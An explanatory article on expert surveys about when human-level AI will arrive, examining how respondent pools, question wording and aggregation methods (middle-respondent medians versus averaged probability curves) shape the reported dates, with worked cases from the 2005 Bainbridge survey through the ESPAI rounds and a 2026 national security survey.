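# Expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive: how the choice of respondents and the wording of questions shape the answers

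## What these surveys ask and what a median date means

In a timeline survey, researchers ask people when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability, usually the human level or something close to it. The AI researcher Donald Michie ran one in 1972, and by January 2015 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, knew of twelve. Most surveys are of people who work on AI, since they know the technology and have watched it develop. That is a decent reason to ask them, but it doesn't make their forecasts reliable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that AI researchers, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. Still, nobody can avoid guessing. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods that a government choosing between hurrying a technology along and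 regulating it is already acting on a guess about the future. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide.

The answers vary widely. A 2005 survey of 26 technology experts, mostly from government, laboratories and academia, gave a median date of 2085 for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The survey gave a date of 2042 for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for when they could take over every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

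Nineteen years of progress in AI might explain the change from 2085 to 2042, but it can't explain the 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098, because both dates came from the same survey in the same month. The gap also doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. In the 2023 round, which Grace describes as very similar in method to the others, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to a question about either tasks or occupations.

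### From an answer to a curve

The simplest survey question has respondents choose from ranges of years. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers had attendees vote for "within 10 years", "between 11 and 25 years" and so on, up to "never". Such a vote shows roughly which date each person favours, but not how sure they are. Someone almost certain of 2040 would give the same answer as someone who picked it with little confidence.

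Later survey-makers therefore mostly ask for probabilities, in one of two formats. In a fixed-probabilities question, they name the probabilities, typically 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent gives the year by which the event is that likely to have happened. In a fixed-years question, they name the years, and the respondent gives the probability that the event will have happened by each. For human-level AI, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years. Either format produces three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent.

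The three pairs can be plotted on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side, and joined by a smooth rising line. If *T* is the year in which the event happens, the line is *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The line never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The respondent's 50% year is the value of *t* at which *F*(*t*) = 0.5.

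Someone who answers 2030, 2045 and 2090 for the 10%, 50% and 90% points thinks the event is as likely to come before 2045 as after, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2030 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't come by 2090. It is easy to misread the 50% year as a prediction that the event will happen then. Real answers are about as spread out as these. When Grace and colleagues combined the 2023 responses on machines that outperform people at every task, the 10% year was 2027 and the 50% year was 2047. The 10% year may well matter more to anyone whose job is to prepare for the event, but press reports tend to leave it out.

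The dates are also conditional. Both AI Impacts and earlier survey-makers told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who expects a great war to halt research for decades has to set that expectation aside, so their 50% year without the assumption could be later than the one they give.

### Two numbers that both go by "the median"

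There are two common ways to reduce a few hundred survey answers to one date, and both results are called the "median".

One way to get a median date is to line up every respondent's 50% year from earliest to latest and take the middle one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) did this with 170 responses collected in 2012 and 2013. The median was 2040, while the mean of the same answers was 2081. The mean is so much later because respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers raise it a lot. Respondents could also tick "never", which seven did for the 50% point and 28 for the 90% point. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the calculation. A "never" belongs at the late end of the line, so leaving these answers out makes the median earlier, probably by little at the 50% point and by more at the 90% point.

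AI Impacts instead fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three pairs, then averages the curves year by year: *F̄*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *Fᵢ*(*t*), where *n* is the number of respondents. It calls the result the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which this forecast passes 50%. That date need not match any respondent's answer. There are other ways to combine the answers, and Tom Adamczewski revised this one in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

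Different ways of combining the same forecasts can give different dates, as an example with three invented respondents shows. Ana gives the event a 50% chance by 2035, 75% by 2045 and 90% by 2060. Ben gives it 50% by 2045 and 65% by 2060. Chloe gives it 2% by 2045, 5% by 2060 and 50% by 2150. The median of their 50% years is Ben's, 2045. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives 42% by 2045 and 53% by 2060, so the averaged curve reaches 50% in the mid-2050s, about ten years after the median. The mean of the three 50% years is 2077.

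If Ana becomes more confident, giving 99% by 2045 while keeping her 50% year at 2035, the averaged curve passes 50% at about 2045. The middle respondent's date doesn't change, because nobody's 50% year has moved. If Chloe instead moves her 50% year from 2150 to 2300, the plain average rises by fifty years, the averaged curve shifts only slightly, and the middle respondent's date stays the same. Respondents' confidence can therefore change the aggregate forecast without changing the middle-respondent median. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and a date from AI Impacts are different statistics, even apart from any differences in who answered and what they were asked.

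A narrow error band around an aggregate forecast can also be mistaken for agreement among respondents. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, though the researchers hadn't come to agree with one another. Grace and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the larger sample, which gave a more precise estimate of the average view.

It also matters whether a writer gives a forecast as a date or as a number of years away. Grace (2022) gives a date of 2061 for the 2016 survey, 45 years away, and 2059 for the 2022 survey, 37 years away. The number of years away fell by eight, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the date moved by only two. (The later paper gives 2060 for the 2022 survey, which would make the change in date one year.) Similarly, Portfolio states that the horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Of that 27-year difference, eight years are the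 passage of time and 19 are a change in what researchers expect.

### The events and the people

"Human-level AI" is too vague to forecast, so survey designers write their own definitions. The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom had earlier used the same name for a much lower bar, a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". From here on, HLMI has the AI Impacts meaning unless noted otherwise.

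Full automation of labor (FAOL), also from the AI Impacts surveys, is the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both HLMI and FAOL, so neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

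Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best-known term and has the least settled meaning. Broadly, it is AI with human-level ability across many kinds of work, but each survey-maker sets the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. In an October 2026 poll, the news site Cybernews instead described it as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was first trained for.

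A framing effect is a difference in people's answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it is about. The 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is a framing effect only if the two terms describe the same event, which Grace and colleagues leave open.

The respondent pool is the group from which a survey-maker chooses people to invite, and it is always larger than the group that replies. For the December 2024 survey, the pool was authors who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If people who did not reply hold different views from those who did, the result has non-response bias, which a larger sample does not correct.

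Some surveys include people who are not AI specialists. Superforecasters are generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, where organisers score predictions against what later happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, questions them alongside experts and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It then measures each group's accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

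### The choices, in order

A survey-maker has six decisions to take before there is any median to report, and a reader can check a finished survey in the same order:

1. Whom to invite, and so whose opinion counts as expert.
2. How to invite them: what the message reveals about the topic, whether there is payment, how many reminders go out.
3. Which event to ask about, and in what words.
4. Whether respondents supply years, probabilities or a choice among bands.
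5. How to combine the answers into one curve or one date.
6. Whether to ask also if the outcome would be good or bad for humanity, and on what scale.

The table below identifies the main surveys. Müller and Bostrom's paper preserves the details of several small early ones, including the AI@50 vote, whose results had gone unpublished until they got them from the organisers. It also describes a 2009 survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel and a 2011 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom. AI Impacts calls its own series the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and the respondent numbers for it come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out who sits on LEAP. For the Cybernews poll, the details are in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

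Müller and Bostrom counted a person once for each group he or she belonged to, so the 170 responses in the column of respondent numbers may come from somewhat fewer people. In the ESPAI rounds, nobody sees every question. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, 1,714 gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

| Year | Survey | Respondent pool | Respondents | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 67 | Computing with "intelligence at adult human level" |
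| 2005 | Brain-equivalence survey | Technology experts, mostly from government, laboratories and academia | 26 | Machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" |
| 2006 | AI@50 vote | Attendees of the Dartmouth conference | 123 on this question | Machines able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence |
| 2009 | Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel | Attendees of the AGI 2009 conference | 21 | Passing a Turing test (imitating a human in conversation); passing a third-grade school exam; Nobel-level research |
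| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Attendees of the Winter Intelligence Conference | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of AI conferences in Thessaloniki and Oxford; members of the Greek AI association; 100 top-cited AI authors | 170 | HLMI in the lower sense: most professions, as well as a typical human |
| 2016 | ESPAI | Authors at two leading AI venues | 352 | HLMI and FAOL |
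| 2022 | ESPAI | Authors at two leading AI venues | 738 | HLMI and FAOL |
| 2023 | ESPAI | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | HLMI and FAOL |
| 2024 | ESPAI | Authors at six leading AI venues | 1,580 | HLMI and FAOL |
| From 2025 | LEAP | Computer scientists, economists and technologists; superforecasters; the public | Standing panel with monthly surveys | Many separate questions on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects |
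| 2026 | Cybernews | Researchers who have written or contributed to AI papers, preprints included | 103 | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks, at least as well as a well-trained person |

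## A worked case: the 2005 survey that gave 2085

The 2085 date comes from a ten-page appendix to *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2005), by William Sims Bainbridge and Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation. The book is mostly about "NBIC convergence", the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The foundation and the US Department of Commerce had sponsored a conference on the subject in 2001, and others followed in Los Angeles in 2003 and New York in 2004. Each conference led to a book. By the third book, contributors had proposed a great many things that convergence might make possible, and Bainbridge wanted to know how far off they were.

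He listed 76 of the applications that came up most often and asked 26 contributors when people might achieve each one and how beneficial it would be on a scale from 0 to 10. The brain-equivalence question was one of the 76 items, alongside smart clothing, shape-changing aircraft wings and surgery by nanorobots. Each respondent had 152 judgments to make, so they probably didn't spend long on it.

### Who the 26 were

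Bainbridge describes the 26 as authors and presenters from the first three conferences, but he doesn't name them or explain how he chose them. He also doesn't say how many people he approached, so the response rate can't be calculated. The pool was larger than 26, since the third book alone has 35 named authors. They wrote on nanotechnology in medicine, the ethics of memory drugs, the handling of scientific evidence in court, and the trouble computer scientists and earthquake engineers had working together. A few wrote on topics closer to AI, with one covering human-computer interaction and a team of eleven covering computer architectures inspired by biology.

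The usual description of the respondents, as technology experts mostly from government, laboratories and academia, comes from AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* (2014). AI Impacts inferred it from the contributors to what appears to be one of the reports. They included a division director at the National Science Foundation, someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories, and few worked in AI. This is good evidence about the pool but weaker evidence about the 26, because computer scientists may have been over- or underrepresented among them.

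Bainbridge and Roco open the book by describing the four fields as merging "apparently at an accelerating rate", and the 26 contributors dated 55 of the 76 applications to 2030 or earlier. General pessimism about technological progress therefore can't explain the 2085 date for brain equivalence.

Bainbridge wrote that he "could not expect" the contributors "to predict accurately", and that he wanted their professional judgment of how far there was still to go. He reported median dates so that extreme answers, such as the rare "never", would have little effect. He reported means for the benefit ratings, and warned that these ratings mixed expertise with personal values.

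### The last item on the list

The contributors estimated when "the computing power and scientific knowledge will exist" for people to make machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The date is therefore when people could build such a machine, possibly some years before anyone finishes one. They had to decide for themselves whether "functionally equivalent" meant matching only what a brain can do or also how it does it.

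The 2085 median is the latest of the 76 in the survey. The earliest is 2010, for virtual-reality battlefields for training soldiers. Seventy-three of the medians fall in 2050 or earlier, and the other two are both 2070. The table lists the 2085 item beside those closest to it in subject.

| Median year | Application, as Bainbridge listed it (shortened) | Mean benefit (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Communication and information systems that learn and adapt, based on an understanding of human behaviour | 7.6 |
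| 2025 | Robots and software agents that work on principles compatible with human goals, awareness and personality | 7.2 |
| 2025 | A portable AI adviser that understands its user's emotions | 7.0 |
| 2030 | Fast interfaces between the human brain and machines | 6.4 |
| 2040 | Machines that adapt to the communication style, social context and needs of their users | 6.9 |
| 2050 | Tools that chart the human mind, including a full map of the brain's connections | 7.8 |
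| 2070 | A description of human intentions, beliefs, desires, feelings and motives as computational processes | 5.1 |
| 2085 | The power and knowledge to build machines functionally equivalent to the brain | 5.6 |

The most telling comparison is with the AI adviser, software that many people would carry with them to help them understand their own feelings and weigh their options. Bainbridge was particularly interested in it and had written a chapter of the same book partly about such a system. The contributors expected it in 2025, sixty years before the brain-equivalent machine. If Bainbridge had asked only about the adviser, his survey might now be known for showing that technology experts thought impressive AI was twenty years away.

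The later median dates look like the stages of a research plan, with the brain mapped by 2050, the mind explained in computational terms by 2070, and the machine built by 2085. The contributors may have thought that engineers would have to understand the brain before they could match it. The medians can't confirm this, because each comes from a separate set of answers, and the person in the middle for one item needn't be in the middle for the next. Some contributors may have expected the machine to be built before the brain was mapped.

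Still, comparisons between items are more reliable than any single date. The same group dated both the adviser and the brain-equivalent machine, so the sixty-year gap between them can't be due to different respondents. The contributors saw the two as very different achievements.

The respondents also rated the brain-equivalent machine among the less beneficial items, at 5.6 against an average of 7.5 for the whole list. Only six items scored lower. Four of those are military: control of weapons and vehicles by thought, which scored lowest at 4.5, and modifying soldiers' biochemistry, uncrewed combat aircraft, and a general package of national security technology, which scored 5.5 each. The other two are virtual reality as comfortable as real life (5.4) and the computational description of the mind (5.1). The technical means to guarantee enough food, clean air and clean water scored highest,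 at 9.2. Bainbridge published nothing that would show whether the 26 respondents were lukewarm about the brain-equivalent machine or split between hope and alarm.

### How far a median of 26 can stray

The median of 26 answers is usually taken as the point halfway between the 13th and 14th earliest. Suppose the 13th answer was 2070 and the 14th and 15th were both 2100. The median would be 2085, a year that nobody gave. If one of the people who gave the 13 earliest dates had given a very late one instead, the median would move fifteen years to 2100, halfway between the old 14th and 15th answers.

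Those answers are invented, but people do tend to choose round years. All 76 of Bainbridge's medians are multiples of five, so either the contributors answered in round years or he rounded the results.

A standard method can put limits on this kind of error. If Bainbridge had drawn his 26 people at random from a large pool of contributors, each would have had a 50% chance of giving a date earlier than the pool's median, *m*. The number of early answers, *K*, would then behave like the number of heads in 26 coin tosses.

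Now put the 26 answers in order. The 8th answer is later than *m* only if seven people or fewer gave an early date. The probability of this is the number of ways to get seven heads or fewer, divided by the number of possible results of 26 tosses:

P(*K* ≤ 7) = [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,7)] / 2²⁶ = 971,712 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.0145

Here C(26,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 26. The 19th answer is earlier than *m* only if seven people or fewer gave a date later than *m*, which has the same probability. The chance that one or the other happens is about 2.9%, so *m* lies between the 8th and 19th answers with about 97% confidence. Using the 9th and 18th answers instead would reduce the confidence to about 92%, below the customary 95%. The method works whatever the spread of opinion in the pool, since it uses only the order of the answers.

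The interval from the 8th answer to the 19th is wide, covering twelve of the 26 answers, or nearly half. In 2023, 1,714 people gave AI Impacts a date for HLMI. For a random sample of that size, the corresponding 95% interval would run from about the 817th answer to the 898th, covering only the middle 5%.

Bainbridge published only the medians, so the gap between the 8th and 19th answers in 2005 is unknown. They could have been 2075 and 2095, or 2045 and 2200. The upper limit, the 19th answer, might not have been a year at all. If between eight and twelve of the 26 respondents had answered "never" to this item, the 19th answer would have been "never" but the median would still have been an ordinary date. This is possible even though Bainbridge remarked that such answers were rare, because he was describing the whole survey. It had up to 1,976 answers (26 people times 76 items), and eight of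 those would be 0.4%.

Finding the original answers would not fully solve the problem either. The 97% figure assumes a random draw, but as far as Bainbridge reports, he did not choose the contributors he consulted at random. People willing to date 76 future technologies may be more excited about the future than colleagues who aren't, or may simply have known him better. The coin-toss calculation does not account for such differences. Even a perfect random sample would have shown only what contributors to NBIC books thought, and Bainbridge would have needed another reason to believe that anyone else agreed.

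### The Dartmouth vote of 2006

A year later, a different group answered a similar question at Dartmouth's AI@50 conference, held fifty years after the summer project there that many people regard as the start of AI research. Over three days, the audience answered 39 multiple-choice questions on wireless voting devices. One question was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The wording is close to a conjecture in the 1956 project's proposal that a machine could be made to simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence".

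Müller and Bostrom report that 50 of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", 41% each. The other 23 thought it could happen within 50 years. The median answer is "more than 50 years" whether one counts the "never" votes as the latest answers or excludes them. The summary of AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) puts this median in the 2050s, but the vote supports only "after 2056". That is as compatible with 2060 or 2500 as it is with 2085, so the vote does little to corroborate the earlier survey.

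It isn't clear whose opinion the vote represents. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suspicion that many of the voters were college students, probably not experts. Moor's *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006) gives this some support, reporting that the US defence research agency DARPA paid for several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend. They know a good deal more about AI than the word "students" suggests, but they could have made up a large part of the 123. The published counts don't separate their votes from those of the senior researchers.

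The senior researchers also disagreed with each other, so excluding the students would not have produced a consensus. Five veterans of the 1956 project attended, and Moor summarises what they expected by 2056. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by then but not assured. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would fall short of it, though they would do more planning and have something like feelings. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who was not one of the five, was confident that AI would pass a Turing test within 25 years, and many in the audience disagreed with him.

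Two other questions from the first day are more informative than the famous one. Both were about understanding the brain well enough to simulate human thought in a machine. One covered the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", and the other covered its architecture, meaning how the brain organises its control. The percentages below come from the counts in Müller and Bostrom.

| Question at AI@50 | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
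|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |

The share who expected success within fifty years was more than twice as high for the questions about understanding as for the question on simulating intelligence. Fewer people answered the questions about understanding, but that hardly explains the difference, because the number who expected success was higher too. For the brain's basic operations, 44 people picked a date within fifty years or thought we already understood enough, compared with 23 for simulating intelligence.

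It makes sense to expect understanding before construction, as Bainbridge's contributors also seem to have done. But the size of the change in "never" votes is odd. If people can understand the brain well enough to simulate thought, it is not obvious why they could never build a machine that does so. The phrase "every other aspect" of intelligence may explain the change, since a person who doubts that machines could match even one aspect, such as imagination, has to answer "never". Muehlhauser also suspected that some people took the question to be partly about machine consciousness. On either explanation, many "never" voters would have been rejecting an extreme standard and might have given a date for a less demanding one.

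### Pool or wording?

The choice of respondents and the wording of the question could each explain the 2085 date. Few of the contributors worked in AI, and specialists might have given an earlier date. But the question asked about equivalence to a human brain, which may seem harder to almost anyone than, say, doing most people's jobs. If so, specialists would have given a late date too.

Comparing Bainbridge's result with other surveys doesn't show whether the respondents or the wording led to the late date, because those surveys differ in both. AI Impacts lists a third early survey, which Bruce Klein ran in 2007. He asked 888 people when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and the median was somewhere between 2030 and 2050. Surpassing human intelligence sounds at least as hard as equalling the brain, yet the date is decades earlier than 2085. That favours the choice of respondents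 as the explanation, particularly as Klein's seem to have been acquaintances of someone enthusiastic about AGI. But they might have taken "human-level intelligence" to mean something looser than a working equivalent of the brain, such as a program that does well on tests, in which case the wording could explain the difference.

The early date for the AI adviser is evidence that the wording contributed to the 2085 answer. Bainbridge's contributors gave that early date when the item described a useful product, so they didn't simply expect AI progress to be slow. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, since an adviser needs only a small part of what a brain can do. AI researchers might well have given the same two dates.

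Bainbridge, Klein and the Dartmouth organisers all asked for a date without a probability. AI Impacts points out that nobody knows what respondents mean by such a date, though it may be the same as a 50% year. It also notes that these three surveys seem to have had more respondents from outside AI than other surveys. Surveys from 2009 to 2013 that did ask for a 50% year gave medians between 2035 and 2050, but they also differed in their respondents and definitions.

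Bainbridge would have needed a second pool of respondents and a second question to separate the two explanations. He could have asked his contributors and a group of AI researchers both the brain-equivalence question and one about machines able to do most human jobs. Comparing the two groups' medians on the same question would have shown the effect of the pool, and comparing one group's medians on the two questions would have shown the effect of the wording. The four medians together would also have shown whether the wording affected one group more than the other.

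The survey covered only one of the four combinations of group and question. The contributors were asked about brain equivalence and answered 2085. Suppose AI researchers would have answered 2050 to the question about jobs. If they would also have said 2085 for brain equivalence, the 35-year difference would be due entirely to the wording. If the contributors would also have said 2085 for jobs, it would be due entirely to the choice of respondents. Any mixture of the two would fit the published result equally well. Someone who quotes 2085 as the opinion of people outside AI is assuming that the wording made little difference, and someone who quotes it as the date for a machine equal to the brain is assuming that the choice of respondents made little difference.

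## Deciding whom to ask

Unlike Bainbridge, some researchers have asked several groups the same question and published each group's answer. When the wording and timing are the same, a difference between the groups' answers comes either from who is in them or from chance, and chance is a less plausible explanation when the groups are larger.

People outside AI mostly haven't given later dates than people inside it. Among AI researchers, the dates differ most by where the researchers went to university, while seniority and fame seem to make no difference.

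### Four groups of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent one short questionnaire to four groups with different outlooks. The attendees of a Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI were mostly theorists who did little technical work and often doubted claims of easy progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI research, gave one of the keynotes. Most people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, by contrast, were technical researchers who thought the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. The third group was the Greek AI association, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited authors, who were senior, mostly technical, and in many cases American.

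All four groups gave years for HLMI in the survey's lower sense (most human professions).

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference, Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
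| All four | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The groups' 50% years are at most ten years apart, and the Thessaloniki theorists gave a slightly earlier year than the most-cited authors. The 90% years span 28 years, but the latest comes from the Greek group, which had only as many respondents as Bainbridge's survey.

The groups disagreed much more about other questions. When asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group but none of the most-cited authors selected whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software). The AGI group's median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% for the most-cited authors. So two groups can give similar dates for HLMI while disagreeing about how it will be achieved and what will follow.

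The combined 50% year is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups all gave 2048 or later. The AGI attendees made up 20% of those invited but 42% of the replies, which pulled the combined date towards theirs. If each group had counted equally, the date would probably have been a few years later. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the 50% date as "around 2040-2050", which represents the four groups better than 2040 alone.

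### People who come to AGI conferences

The early date from the Oxford group resembles an older result. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference. The median years for a 50% chance were 2030 for an AI that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for a Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level research. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) also lists 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The respondents didn't think money was the main obstacle. Imagining an extra $100 billion in funding ($1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error) moved their dates by only a few years.

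Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) called their respondents "leading specialists" in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article about the results. The label is a bit generous, since six of the 21 were PhD students and one was a patent attorney, though 17 were actively doing AI research. Respondents also answered on paper without anonymity, which may have made it awkward to express strong doubts at a conference devoted to AGI.

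AI Impacts accepts that the conference attendees were experts but thinks they were "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. The conference was for people working directly towards AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to spend a career on it or to fly to Washington to discuss it. This self-selection into the field can bias a survey even if everyone invited replies, because the bias is already in the pool of people invited.

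The effect was visible around 2010 but not enormous. Attendees of the 2009 and 2012 AGI conferences both gave 2040, but for different milestones. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) polled 35 people at another conference and produced 10%, 50% and 90% years of 2028, 2050 and 2150, even though many of the same people had been at the 2009 conference. Sandberg and Bostrom described their respondents as self-selected too. Only the 2012–13 survey compares AGI enthusiasts with other researchers on the same question, and the enthusiasts' 50% year is eight to ten years earlier.

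### Where researchers studied

The 2016 ESPAI had a much bigger division, between respondents from different regions. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The two countries with the most respondents were even further apart, at 28 years for China (2044) and 76 years for the United States (2092). All the respondents had published at at least one of the same two machine-learning conferences in 2015.

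Respondents counted as "from Asia" if they had been undergraduates there, which the survey team used as a stand-in for country of origin. Many of them had since moved to other continents to study or work, so the gap isn't simply between people in Chinese laboratories and people in American ones.

The team also ran a regression to see which characteristics went with later dates. The outcome variable was the logarithm of each respondent's 50% wait in years, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected wait by *e*ᵇ, holding the other variables constant. The coefficient for North America, compared with Asia, was 1.05, which means North Americans expected to wait nearly three times as long (*e*^1.05 ≈ 2.9). Europeans expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as Asians (*b* = 0.52).

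Seniority and citation counts made little difference to the forecasts. Researchers one standard deviation above average in seniority expected a wait about 10% longer, while those one standard deviation above average in citations expected a wait about 10% shorter. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.47 and p = 0.45).

Perhaps the Asian respondents simply tended to give early dates for everything. Their answers about particular jobs don't fit that very well.

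| Years until machines could do the job (50%) | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American respondents gave almost the same date for the automation of truck driving, and Europeans gave the earliest date for the automation of AI research. The regions differed most, in years, on when all occupations would be automated, the most remote and abstract item in the table. That might mean the respondents had similar views of current technology but different views of how far it would eventually go. The regression can't test this, because it shows only that region and date are correlated.

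Whatever the cause of the regional difference, a survey's result depends on where its respondents come from. About 31% of the 2016 respondents had studied in Asia and 25% in North America. If AI Impacts had chosen conferences that attracted more Chinese graduates, it would probably have published an earlier date.

### Company researchers and academics

Of the 2016 respondents, 82% worked in academia and only 21% in industry (some did both), which may also have affected the date they predicted. Since then, a few companies have taken the lead in developing the most capable models, and their researchers seem to see the future differently from academics.

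The evidence comes from interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. The interviews were about whether AI will take over AI research, so they don't give a median date for human-level AI to compare with the surveys.

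Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas would remove. There were exceptions. One professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change rather than the sudden leap others imagine.

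The interviewees explained the division in different ways. A former company researcher thought that people inside the labs expected rapid progress to continue because they had watched models improve so quickly and seen so many objections turn out false. An academic said that anyone who raises the idea of runaway self-improvement at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, which is another example of self-selection. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

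Former employees might help to separate these explanations, because they have worked in a lab but have less reason to promote one. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them. The sample also wasn't random, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude, a model made by one of the companies concerned, to sort the transcripts into the categories they used to compare company researchers with academics.

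Despite the regional result of 2016, one interview is a reason not to assume that Chinese researchers are enthusiastic about every kind of AI forecast. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that when he or she brings up an intelligence explosion on Chinese social media, "people don't think it's possible". This is one person's impression, and an intelligence explosion is a far more dramatic event than HLMI, so the interview doesn't contradict the survey.

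### US national security practitioners

The closest recent counterpart to the 2005 pool is a group of 111 people who work on US national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, supported the project. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and two of the four authors work there.

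The team recruited people through professional networks and then through participants' suggestions. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes. Of the 111 respondents, 16 answered in an interview instead of online. Some 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and their median length of service was ten years. The group included retired generals, former under secretaries and intelligence leaders, along with some academics and private-sector specialists.

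The survey defined "AGI-like systems" as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". The team asked a fixed-probabilities question and treated the year each person gave for a 50% chance as their best guess. The median best guess was 2032. The shares below are differences between the cumulative figures that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published.

| Best guess for AGI-like systems | Share of respondents |
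|---|---|
| 2032 or earlier | 63% |
| 2033 to 2035 | 17% |
| After 2035 | 20% |

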